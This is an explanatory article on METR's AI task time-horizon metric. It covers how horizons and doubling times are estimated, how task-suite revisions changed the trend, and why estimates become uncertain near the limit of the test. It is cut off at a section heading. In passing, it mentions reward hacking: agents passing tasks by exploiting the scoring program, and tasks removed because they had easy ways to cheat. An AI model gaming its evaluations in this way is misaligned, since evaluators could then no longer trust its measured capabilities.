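# What doubling rates in AI task-horizon metrics do and do not imply

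## What is a task time horizon, and what does it measure?

A task time horizon measures an AI system's capability by the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, where length is the time a skilled human needs. The usual rate is 50%. An AI with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

The best-known time horizons come from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a research non-profit that introduced the measure in March 2025. METR plots the horizon of each leading AI model against its release date, and the horizons have doubled every few months. Journalists have compared this growth to Moore's law. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, do not dispute the growth, but they point out that each plotted horizon is a statistical estimate, not a direct physical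 measurement. The meaning of a doubling therefore depends on how METR estimates the horizons.

### Why separate test scores are hard to compare

Researchers usually track AI progress with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems scored by the percentage a model solves. Benchmarks work well enough for ranking models released within a year or two of each other. They fail over longer spans because the problems in one benchmark tend to be of similar difficulty. Models get almost nothing right when the benchmark is new and almost everything right a few years later, when scores can barely rise any further and the benchmark is said to be saturated. GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, would score about zero on any test hard enough to challenge a 2025 model, and the 2025 model would get nearly full marks on any test easy enough for GPT-2.

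The low starting scores are also partly an artefact of how the questions were chosen. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) notes that the makers of some well-known benchmarks, including Humanity's Last Exam, filtered out questions that the best models of the day could answer. A score near zero at launch therefore reflects this filtering as much as the state of AI.

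Before 2025, anyone who asked how far AI had come in six years had to line up a series of different tests and judge by eye how much harder each was than the last. METR researcher David Rein described this problem as the lack of a single y-axis in the podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (Filan, 2026).

Kwa and colleagues introduced the time horizon in a paper that METR first published as *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They took their statistics from item response theory, a method from educational testing that puts the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions on one scale. That scale ordinarily has no unit, since a question counts as hard simply because few people get it right. Kwa and colleagues instead set each task's difficulty by how long the task takes a human, so a model's ability is expressed in minutes and hours, and a three-second task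 and an eight-hour task fit on the same scale. Nguyen and Fithian regard this anchoring to an outside scale as the method's key idea. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a rival measure from the research group Epoch AI, has no such anchor. This lets it combine many benchmarks, but its scores have no everyday meaning.

In the interview, Filan raised a good objection to using time as the measure of difficulty. Multiplying 67 by 34 on paper takes a couple of minutes, and so does solving a simple differential equation for people who know how, yet most would call the equation harder. Rein replied that METR wants to leave expertise out. Models already did very well on benchmarks of rare knowledge while still struggling with tasks that any office worker could manage. The time a task takes someone with the relevant training should more closely track the number of steps it requires. Rein admitted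 that this is hard to pin down, and some of METR's tasks depend more on expertise than on a long run of steps. Still, because METR chose time, the horizon hardly reflects how rare a skill is.

### Building the tasks

Kwa and colleagues used 170 tasks. The shortest are 66 "software atomic actions" (SWAA), single steps of a programmer's work that take 1 to 30 seconds. Another 97 come from HCAST, a set of problems in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning that take from a minute to about 30 hours. The other seven are open-ended machine learning research problems from RE-Bench, each rated at a fixed eight hours.

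| Human time | Task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick out the shell script from four file names |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a script that converts data from one format to another, inferring the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Make a tool for testing trading strategies about 30 times faster by writing custom code for graphics chips |

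The SWAA tasks were written for the study because GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, scored zero on everything in HCAST and RE-Bench. Without some very short tasks, the oldest models would have had no measurable horizon. To avoid bias, the tasks were written before any model had attempted them.

Each task comes with written instructions and a program that marks the result, so no human judge has to decide whether an attempt succeeded. If the program scores on a continuous scale, an attempt counts as a success when it reaches a threshold set at roughly human level. METR (2026) has since enlarged the suite to 228 tasks in its January update, raising the number that last eight hours or more from 14 to 31.

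### Timing the humans

To find a task's length, METR pays skilled people to do it and times them. Each timed attempt is a human baseline. For HCAST and RE-Bench, the baseliners were professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average. They worked in the same computer environment as the AI agents. On HCAST, they earned bonuses for succeeding and for beating one another's times, and METR recorded their screens to prevent cheating. The 2025 study used more than 800 baselines, totaling 2,529 hours of work. METR's own staff did the SWAA tasks in a custom web app, because the ordinary set-up adds seconds of overhead, which would greatly distort the measured length of a two-second task.

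When several people complete a task, METR takes the geometric mean of their times, which is the *n*th root of the product of the *n* times. If three people need one, two and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two hours and twenty minutes. Completion times have a long upper tail, and the geometric mean keeps one slow worker from dominating the result. It also predicted the models' performance better than the ordinary average did. In a January note on the limitations of time horizons, METR (2026) put the average task length about 25% higher with the ordinary average.

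Failed human attempts do not count, which is more contentious. If an expert gives up after three hours, that is surely some evidence that the task takes longer than three hours. Kwa and colleagues discarded failures for two reasons. They had too few attempts per task to make good use of the failures, and many failures had causes that would not apply to a machine. People got bored, lacked the particular expertise, or gave up early because the pay scheme rewarded moving on to a task they could finish sooner. Kwa and colleagues concede that dropping failures makes the long tasks look shorter than they are, because often fewer than half of the human attempts at those tasks succeeded. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) counted the failures and found horizons 28 to 47% longer, with almost the same doubling time.

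Kwa and colleagues also measured the human baseliners the same way they measured the models. The baseliners, whom METR paid for up to eight hours per task, had a 50% time horizon of about an hour and a half. They think this figure is artificially low, for the same reasons they dropped the failures. The result is a reason not to read "a two-hour horizon" as "equal to a human who has two hours".

Some tasks have no usable human time because nobody attempted them or too few people succeeded, so a researcher or outside expert estimates their length. The original study used such estimates for 21 tasks. Nguyen and Fithian count them for 29% of the tasks in the 228-task suite.

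### Running the agents and fitting the curve

A language model by itself only produces text. To test one, METR adds a scaffold, a program that lets the model run commands, read the results and continue. The model and scaffold together are called an agent. In the 2025 study, each agent attempted each task about eight times, with no task-specific prompting. METR's reviewers also check suspicious runs for reward hacking, in which an agent gets a passing score by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the task.

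The result is a success rate for every pairing of agent and task. Short tasks mostly show high rates and long tasks low ones, with plenty of scatter. METR summarises the pattern for each agent with a smooth curve:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the predicted probability that the agent succeeds, and t is the length of the task in human time. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), turns any number into a probability, with large negative numbers giving values near 0, zero giving one half, and large positive numbers giving values near 1. The parameters h and β describe the agent. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly p falls as tasks get longer.

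For an agent with h = 120 minutes and β = 0.6, the difference in natural logs for a 15-minute task is log 120 − log 15 = log 8, or about 2.08. Multiplying by 0.6 gives 1.25, and σ(1.25) is about 0.78, so the agent should succeed on about 78% of attempts. For an eight-hour task (480 minutes), the difference in logs is −1.39, the product is −0.83, and the predicted success rate is 30%.

Under the formula, the odds of success, p/(1 − p), equal (h/t)ᵝ. Each doubling of task length reduces the odds by the same proportion, about a third when β = 0.6, so success declines gradually, with no sudden drop at two hours. An agent with the same horizon but β = 2 would have a predicted success rate of 98% on the 15-minute task and 6% on the eight-hour one. Someone who knew only the horizon could not tell the two agents apart. The same curve also gives a horizon for any other success rate, including the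 80% horizon, which METR also publishes and which is always shorter than the 50% one.

METR's software finds the h and β that make the observed successes and failures most probable. It fits each agent separately, as METR (2026) explained in a March note on its modelling assumptions. Tasks come in families of similar problems, such as crosswords of different sizes. To limit the influence of large families, the software weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of sixteen tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones.

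The 50% in the definition is an average across tasks of a given length, and an agent's chance of success can differ from one task to another. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page on which it publishes its measurements, gives the example of an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent solved about a third every time, failed about a third every time, and solved the remaining third in some runs but not others.

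The curve gives an average over the tasks of a given length that happen to be in the suite. Nguyen and Fithian formally define an agent's horizon relative to a population of tasks, so the same agent can have a different horizon on a different population.

### From horizons to a doubling time

METR plots each model's horizon against the date on which its developer announced it, with the horizons on a logarithmic scale. On such a scale steady doubling looks like a straight line. Kwa and colleagues fitted one by ordinary least squares:

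log(horizon) = a + b × release date

The doubling time is log 2 divided by the slope b. For models from 2019 to early 2025, it was 207 days, or roughly seven months. The method uses release dates only at this stage, not in the success curves, so it does not force the horizons to grow exponentially.

A rough calculation from two models gives a similar doubling time. GPT-2 had a horizon of about 2 seconds, and o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025, had one of 110 minutes. The horizon grew by a factor of 3,300, or nearly twelve doublings, in a little over six years, which is about one doubling every six months. The fitted line rises slightly more slowly because it uses all the models, and o3 lies above it.

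The paper expresses more confidence in the slope than in any single horizon. If the suite contains tasks that suit machines unusually well, every model's horizon will be too long. If the error is a similar factor for all models, the trend line moves up but its slope stays the same. An error factor that grows or shrinks with task length would change the slope.

A doubling time of D months means growth by a factor of 2^(12/D) in a year, so a doubling time of seven months means growth of about 3.3 times a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's January 2026 update, put the recent pace at about 10 times a year, which corresponds to a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Halving the doubling time squares the yearly factor. After two years, a one-hour horizon would be about 11 hours at the slower pace and about 100 hours at the faster one.

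### Running time, long lists and newcomers

The hours in a time horizon measure how long tasks take a human, though many people read them as how long an AI can work unattended. The time the agent spends does not enter the calculation. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write a piece of code in one go and have less to look up. An agent could therefore finish a two-hour task in well under an hour. If an agent ran for thirty hours on a job a person would finish in one, that would not be evidence that it can do thirty-hour tasks.

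Combining many short tasks does not make a long one. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people, or a thousand copies of an AI, could take one problem each and finish in an hour. A long task in METR's sense does not split up like that. The typical case is debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. METR's January note therefore describes the horizon as the amount of *serial* human labour that an AI can replace with a 50% success rate.

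The humans in the definition are METR's baseliners, who are skilled but new to the project. They get the same instructions and files as the agent, but they lack what METR calls context, such as familiarity with the code, memories of earlier bugs, and a sense of what the organisation wants. This makes the comparison fair, since the agent lacks that context too, but it also means the tasks take longer than they would for an insider. METR advises thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours.

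Kwa and colleagues had both maintainers and outside contractors work on five real issues from one of METR's own code repositories. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. One repair took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. Three AI models then attempted the same issues. They did about as well as their success curves would predict for tasks of the contractors' length, and worse than the curves would predict for tasks of the maintainers' length. Five issues is a very small sample, but the result supports measuring a task's length by how long it takes a newcomer.

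Newcomers spend part of their time getting started. In recordings of 50 baselines, people doing tasks of 5 to 15 minutes spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

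## How fast has the horizon been doubling?

METR has published doubling times ranging from about seven months to about three. The estimates use overlapping data and much the same method. Most of the difference comes from the choice of start year for the fitted line and the choice of task suite used to measure the horizons.

After Kwa and colleagues published their estimate of 207 days, METR kept measuring new models on the same tasks, a suite now called TH1, and the doubling time began to look shorter. In the LessWrong post *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) put it at around 135 days for the first eight months of 2025, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically.

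In January 2026 METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on its enlarged suite, TH1.1, and gave doubling times for three periods. METR's November 20 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), adds a suite of longer tasks, TH2, and gives the latest estimate of the doubling time, about 3.6 months.

| Published | Period | Suite | Models on suite (best at release) | Doubling time | Confidence interval | Growth per year |
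|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | TH1 | — | 207 days | — | 3.4× |
| January 2026 | 2019 to 2025 | TH1 | 33 (17) | 196 days | 162–223 | 3.6× |
| January 2026 | 2019 to 2025 | TH1.1, with TH1 for the oldest models | 14 (11) | 196 days | — | 3.6× |
| January 2026 | Since 2023 | TH1 | 33 (17) | 165 days | 129–211 | 4.6× |
| January 2026 | Since 2023 | TH1.1 | 14 (11) | 131 days | 107–161 | 6.9× |
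| January 2026 | Since 2024 | TH1 | 33 (17) | 109 days | — | 10× |
| January 2026 | Since 2024 | TH1.1 | 14 (11) | 89 days | — | 17× |
| November 2026 | To late 2026 | TH1.1 and TH2 | — | about 3.6 months (110 days) | — | 10× |

The model counts are for whole suites, but the fits that start in 2024 use only some of those models. METR gave no intervals for the since-2024 figures.

According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the original plot showed a doubling every four months, but the original paper's figure was seven. The range also explains this discrepancy, since four months is close to the since-2023 rate on TH1.1, while seven months is a six-year average. The new figure of 3.6 months is also a recent rate, so the four-month figure covers a more similar period than the seven-month one.

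### What the start date does

The horizons of a few models show where the different slopes come from. Except in the last row, the figures are in minutes, with confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | Release | Horizon on TH1 | Horizon on TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 [2.5–10.3] | 3.5 [1.6–6.9] |
| GPT-4 (November version) | November 2023 | 8.5 [4.0–16.1] | 3.6 [1.6–7.5] |
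| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 9.2 [4.2–18.1] | 5 [3–10] |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 [28–94] | 60 [32–106] |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 [68–281] | 214 [117–480] |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 [110–1,268] | 320 [170–729] |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | — | about 12 hours [5.3–66 hours] |

Growth has been uneven. From GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-4, the horizon doubled roughly every seven months. Over the next fourteen months, up to GPT-4o, it grew by only about half a doubling on TH1.1. It then rose twelvefold in the nine months to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, doubling about every two and a half months. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, it doubled about every 3.7 months. Most of these horizons are uncertain by a factor of about two in either direction, so the rate for any one period is very rough. Still, the slowdown after GPT-4 and the surge after GPT-4o are large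 enough to affect every fit in the first table.

A trend line that starts in 2019 averages over all of these stretches. Its slope depends heavily on GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, because the points furthest from the average date have the most influence in a least-squares fit, and these three models are much older than the rest. A line that starts in 2023 drops them but keeps the slow year after GPT-4. A line that starts in 2024 begins near the end of the slow stretch and includes the whole surge. It therefore gives the shortest doubling time METR has published, 89 days, which is also the one that depends most on the choice of start date.

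Rates for single years are even less reliable. METR later found a doubling time of 109 days for 2024 onward on the same suite, which is shorter than both ryan_greenblatt's 185 days for 2024 and the 135 days for early 2025. Each window has so few models that one or two new releases can change the estimate a lot.

### How the January 2026 revision steepened the trend

The move from TH1 to TH1.1 shortened the since-2023 doubling time from 165 days to 131, or about 26% more doublings a year. This came from changes in the measured horizons, not from new models. METR had measured fewer models on the new suite, and nearly all of them already had TH1 horizons. The horizons of the two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%.

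TH1.1 gives a steeper trend than TH1 because it lowers the early horizon estimates and raises the late ones. The horizon grew 26-fold from the first GPT-4 to GPT-5 on TH1 and 61-fold on TH1.1. The two models were released about 29 months apart, so the implied doubling time falls from 6.2 months to 4.9.

METR had added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53 others. Most of the removed or changed tasks had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or an easy way to cheat. METR explains the new slope by saying that the added tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. It considers TH1.1 the better suite but concedes that, because it had no rigid rule for choosing tasks, the new suite measures a slightly different quantity.

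METR had also changed the software it used to run the agents, from its own Vivaria to Inspect, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute. To separate the two changes, METR ran five models on the old tasks under both systems. GPT-4o's horizon dropped from 9.2 minutes to 6.0 minutes and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 minutes to 164 minutes, so the software may account for some of the steeper trend. But on the new tasks, the three models METR tested under both systems had almost the same horizons. METR attributes most of the change to the tasks and to random variation between runs.

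The new estimate of 131 days lies just inside the old estimate's interval of 129 to 211 days, but that doesn't settle whether the change from 165 days is statistically meaningful. METR computes its intervals by resampling tasks and runs, so they indicate how much the estimate would move with an entirely new set of tasks. The two suites share 155 tasks, some of them in altered form, and that overlap makes a shift of this size more surprising.

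The revision left the doubling time over the full period unchanged at 196 days. METR could not easily rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which would have needed a substantially different scaffold, so it combined their TH1 horizons with the TH1.1 horizons of later models. The combined points fit a straight line slightly less well than the original ones did.

### The November 2026 report

By spring 2026 the best models were becoming too capable for TH1.1 to measure well. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that suite. It had published no horizons for several other recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The series stopped there, as Nguyen and Fithian note, until the November report introduced TH2.

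TH2 contains tasks that should take people far longer than those in the earlier suites. METR also tested models on open-ended work that calls for judgment, but the headline horizons come from tasks with checkable answers. On these, Kinniment and colleagues found 50% horizons of up to 27 hours for models that outsiders can use. That figure excludes stronger models that companies have kept internal.

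Some press reports give a longer horizon. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) credits The Information with the claim that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. A 40-hour week is about 50% longer than 27 hours, so "a work week" is at best a generous rounding, and 27 hours is the better figure. Faisal also points out that most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, so even the 27 hours is approximate.

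Calculating a growth rate from one TH1.1 horizon and one TH2 horizon would be a mistake. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. Going from 12 hours to 27 in nine months is little more than one doubling, but this apparent sharp slowdown may not be real. The 12 hours could have been as low as 5.3, and models may find an eight-hour task harder in one suite than in the other. The January revision had already changed GPT-5's horizon by more than half with a much smaller change of tasks. METR's estimated doubling time across both suites, 3.6 months, is based on more than one pair of models.

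A forecast from early 2026 shows how much the choice of doubling time matters. In January, Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest measured horizon, at about five hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, recalls that the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Because the recent pace might be faster, Cotra chose a median of 24 hours, with 15 and 40 hours as the 20th and 80th percentiles. The doubling time since 2023, 131 days, would have given about 40 hours, and the doubling time since 2024, 89 days, would have given well over 100.

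By March, after the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6, Cotra considered her January forecast much too conservative. The 27 hours reported in November is close to the forecast's original median. If hours on TH2 are comparable to hours on TH1.1, which is very uncertain, the forecast was better than Cotra thought in March, and a forecast based on the 89-day rate would have been far too high.

### Exponential, or something faster?

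A doubling time is only a good summary if the growth is exponential. To test that, one writes down several possible curves, fits each to the same models and compares the errors. With *h* for the horizon and *d* for the release date, the main candidates are:

- **Linear**, h = a + b × d. The horizon gains the same number of minutes each year.
- **Exponential**, log h = a + b × d. This is the line behind METR's doubling times.
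- **Hyperbolic**, h = A/(D − d). Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and the horizon becomes infinite at date D.
- **Logistic**, h = L/(1 + e^(−k(d − m))). Growth looks exponential at first, then levels off at a ceiling L.

In 2025 METR fitted linear, hyperbolic and exponential curves to the horizons of models released between early 2019 and March 2025, and reports that the exponential fitted much better than the other two. A rough check with three models shows why the linear curve fits poorly. A straight line from GPT-2's two seconds to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 56 minutes would put GPT-4 at 38 minutes. An exponential through the same two points would put it at about 5 minutes, close to its measured horizon of 5.4 minutes on TH1.

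The early part of a logistic curve is almost indistinguishable from an exponential, so until growth slows, the data contain hardly any information about the curve's ceiling. Small changes in the data then produce very different estimates of the ceiling. METR sets the logistic aside for this reason and because it has seen no sign of a slowdown. That choice is sensible for describing past growth, but it does not rule out a later ceiling.

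METR ran its comparison before most of the fast growth had happened. With TH1.1, the exponential does worse on the same three-model check. It still puts GPT-4 at a little over 5 minutes, but GPT-4's revised horizon is 3.5 minutes, so the middle of the curve falls below the line. We would expect this if growth had sped up. It could come from a hyperbolic curve, or from two exponentials with a change of slope between them.

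The commentary *METR time horizons now 10x year* favours the view that growth sped up, from about 3 times a year before 2024 to the recent 10. It links the faster pace to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, and expects a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once this training takes up a sizable share of computing budgets. METR's November rate also works out at about 10 times a year, so there was no sign of that slowdown by late 2026.

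Choosing between such curves by how closely they fit is risky, because a curve with more adjustable parameters can fit noise. A fairer method is to hide some of the data, fit each curve to the rest and see which best predicts the hidden points. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) applied this test to four measures of AI capability, with linear and hyperbolic trends among the candidates. Three of the four showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, which fits the timing of the surge in METR's data.

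Part of the surge may come from measuring difficulty in human time. When Nguyen and Fithian estimated from the data how difficulty for AI rises with the time a task takes humans, they found almost no rise between 2 and 30 minutes. In that range, a small gain in ability produces a large gain in horizon. The horizons of GPT-4 and GPT-4o were both in this range and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was past it, so the doublings between GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet took unusually little gain in ability. This cannot explain why the horizon kept doubling every three or four months afterwards, because difficulty rises steadily again from an hour upwards.

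Errors in the task lengths are unlikely to be the explanation either. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) suggests that correcting for them might cut the leading models' 50% horizons by around 30%, though the cut could be anywhere from nothing to 60%. A 30% cut would remove about half a doubling, and the horizon doubled six and a half times between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5.

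A single steady rate describes growth since 2019 poorly, and growth has been faster since some point in 2024. It is much less clear whether growth is still accelerating. If the curve were hyperbolic, the doubling time should have kept shrinking through 2026. METR's November figure of about 110 days is shorter than the 131 days it found for 2023 onward but longer than the 89 days for 2024 onward. Taken at face value, that looks more like one change of rate than continuous acceleration, but the comparison is across different task suites, and the 89-day figure was the least certain of the January estimates. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis on LessWrong, concludes that the data do not settle the shape of the curve.

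The best evidence for a further acceleration comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is not measured in units of human time. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR report of November 5, which found that Anthropic's progress on the index had been about twice as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. This result covers only one company. If time horizons had sped up by the same factor, they would now be doubling about every two months or less, and METR's November estimate is much slower than that.

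## How precise are the figures, and what happens near the limit of the test?

METR can estimate the doubling time much more precisely than the horizon of any one model. On TH1, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 289 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 110 to 1,268 minutes. On the same suite, the interval for the doubling time since 2023 extends less than 30% to either side of the estimate. In METR's January note, Thomas Kwa, the lead author of the original paper, admits having no idea whether the true horizon of Opus 4.5 is 3.5 hours or 6.5 hours. Kwa also sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

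### How METR computes the intervals

The intervals come from a bootstrap, a way to estimate how much a result depends on the luck of the sample. Ideally METR would write many separate task suites, test the model on each and see how much the horizon varied. It has only one suite, so its software makes imitation suites by drawing from that one at random:

1. It draws task families from the 80 or so in the suite, putting each one back after drawing it, until it has as many as it started with. Some families come up twice or more and others not at all.
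2. Within each drawn family, it draws tasks in the same way.
3. For each drawn task, it draws from the agent's attempts in the same way.
4. It recalculates the weights, fits the success curve again and records the horizon.

METR resamples its task suite many times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the resulting horizons. The lower bound of 110 minutes for Opus 4.5 means that 2.5% of the resampled suites gave a shorter horizon. Kwa estimates that the whole analysis takes roughly 300,000 curve fits, most of them for these ranges.

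Sampling task families first widens the intervals, as it should, because two tasks from the same family provide less evidence than two unrelated tasks.

Repeated attempts at one task add even less information. If each attempt succeeded independently with the probability given by the success curve, the agent should pass every time or fail every time in about 60% of the sets of attempts. Nguyen and Fithian found that this happened in 83% of them, so an agent's eighth attempt usually ends the same way as its first seven. Running the agents more often would therefore narrow the intervals very little, while adding new tasks would narrow them a lot.

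METR runs the bootstrap separately for each model, but it tests all the models on much the same tasks. A suite that happens to be easy for one model will usually be easy for the others too, so the estimated difference between two models is somewhat more precise than their separate intervals suggest.

In other respects the intervals are too narrow. The software treats every recorded task length as exact and fits the same type of curve in every round, so an error in the lengths or the shape of the curve can make a horizon wrong without widening its interval.

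### Saturation

Dividing each bound by the horizon shows how the uncertainty changes as models approach the limit of the suite.

| Model | Suite | Horizon | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | TH1.1 | 1 hour | 1.9 times shorter | 1.8 times longer |
| GPT-5 | TH1.1 | 3.6 hours | 1.8 times shorter | 2.2 times longer |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | TH1 | 4.8 hours | 2.6 times shorter | 4.4 times longer |
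| Claude Opus 4.5 | TH1.1 | 5.3 hours | 1.9 times shorter | 2.3 times longer |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | TH1.1 | 12 hours | 2.3 times shorter | 5.5 times longer |

The lower bound stays within about a factor of two of the estimate, because the suite has plenty of shorter tasks to establish that a model is at least that capable. The upper bound gets further from the estimate as the horizon gets longer. When METR doubled the number of long tasks in January, the upper bound for Opus 4.5 fell, but one model generation later the upper bound was further from the estimate than Opus 4.5's had been before the change.

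Estimating the task length at which a model succeeds half the time requires shorter tasks that it usually completes and longer ones that it usually fails. If a model solves nearly every task, its horizon could be just beyond the longest tasks or far beyond them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the equivalent problem at the bottom of a test, where a very bad model and an extremely bad one both score 0%.

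By early 2026 Opus 4.6 was getting close to the limit of the test. TH1.1 has no tasks over 30 hours. Cotra counted 19 software engineering tasks in it that should take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved four of them reliably and another ten some of the time, and it never solved the other five.

METR's tasks were too short to cover the lower part of Opus 4.6's success curve. The model had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of roughly 1 hour 10 minutes, which together imply a slope β of about 0.6. With those values, the predicted success rate is still 37% on a 30-hour task and falls to 10% only on tasks of nearly 500 hours, far longer than any METR had. METR estimated the 50% horizon entirely from tasks with a predicted success rate of 37% or more, and few of those were longer than the horizon itself.

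METR's warning about TH1.1 horizons above 16 hours follows from the same arithmetic. For a model with a 16-hour horizon and the same slope, predicted success would fall only from 50% on 16-hour tasks to 41% on the longest tasks in the suite, a difference that is nearly impossible to detect with a handful of tasks.

Sparse data was already a problem at shorter lengths. In 2025, when the best horizons were mostly between one and four hours, the suite had 14 tasks in that range, according to the LessWrong post *how to game the metr plot*. Better performance on a few of them could have noticeably raised a model's horizon.

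### Six estimates for one model

METR's March note on modelling assumptions used Opus 4.6 as its main example because that model was closest to the limit of the test suite. METR analysed the same runs in several ways.

| Analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's published estimate | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Failures on tasks under 15 minutes erased | about 9 hours |
| One slope shared by all models | about 8 hours 20 minutes |
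| Task lengths corrected for noise | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Private tasks only, lengths corrected for noise | 5 hours 20 minutes |

In the second row, METR recalculated the horizon as if Opus 4.6 had passed every attempt at every task under 15 minutes. The horizon drops by three hours, even though this record is strictly better than the real one.

The software picks the curve that makes the observed results most probable, which it does by maximising a score called the log-likelihood. A confident prediction that turns out wrong lowers this score sharply. Suppose the agent fails an attempt at a one-minute task. The failure subtracts 6.9 from the score under a curve that gave the agent a 99.9% chance of success, but only 3.9 under a curve that gave it 98%. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and these failures make the fitted curve lower for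 short tasks and flatter overall.

A few failures on tasks of several minutes can add hours to the horizon, because they flatten the fitted curve and there are too few very long tasks to constrain its other end. Removing those failures raises the slope from about 0.6 to about 0.95. Both curves predict roughly 60% success on a six-hour task, where there is still a fair amount of data, but the steeper curve falls to 50% at 9 hours and the flatter one at 12.

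METR tried eleven alternatives to its standard fit, including simple moving averages and curves that never predict more than 99.5% success. For Opus 4.6, the reasonable alternatives gave 50% horizons that differed by a factor of about 1.5. Most of the alternatives gave shorter horizons than the published one.

To compare the curves, METR removed one task family at a time, fitted each curve to the remaining tasks and checked its predictions for the missing family. A logistic curve with one slope shared by all the models predicted best. A separate slope for each model apparently adds more noise than information. Nguyen and Fithian repeated the comparison with 26 models, and the shared slope did better than METR's standard method on 11 of 12 measures of accuracy. The shared slope puts Opus 4.6 at a little over eight hours, which is a decent reason to think the published 12 hours was too high.

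The shape of the curve also matters for some older models. Nguyen and Fithian improved the predictions further by letting task difficulty rise unevenly with the time humans take. The estimates changed most for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, far from the limit of the suite, and some of the new horizons fell outside METR's 95% intervals.

Until March 3, 2026, METR's software wrongly penalized steep slopes when fitting success curves, which made every curve slightly too flat. Statisticians often use this kind of penalty, called regularization, to stop a model from fitting noise.

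The penalty flattens the fitted curve, which lengthened the horizons of strong models and shortened those of weak ones. Most of a strong model's data comes from task lengths where it succeeds more than half the time, so a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer length. Most of a weak model's data comes from lengths where it usually fails, so a flatter curve reaches 50% at a shorter length. Removing the penalty cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

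Both effects made the trend look steeper, and METR had published its January doubling times before it found the mistake. The distortion was probably small. Cutting Opus 4.5's time horizon by 20% would remove about a third of a doubling from the six and a half since GPT-4 and lengthen the doubling time by about 5%.

METR keeps most of its tasks private so that developers cannot train on them, but about 15% are public, including all five of the RE-Bench tasks in TH1.1. Leaving out the public tasks changes the 50% horizon by no more than 5 to 10% for most models, but cuts it by 40% for Opus 4.6.

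The cause is almost entirely RE-Bench. On four of its five tasks, success rates rose from 0%, 25%, 25% and 50% for Opus 4.5 to 100%, 100%, 86% and 100% for Opus 4.6.

Such a jump on public tasks could mean that the model had seen them in training. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of them, and METR found no sign in simple checks that Opus 4.6 had memorised the RE-Bench tasks. Scores on these tasks depend on making a program faster or a model better, and Opus 4.6 is unusually good at such optimisation on other tasks too. METR therefore thinks the high scores are probably real. If so, about four tasks out of 228 can account for most of the difference between a 7-hour horizon and a 12-hour one, without any cheating.

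### How well METR knows the task lengths

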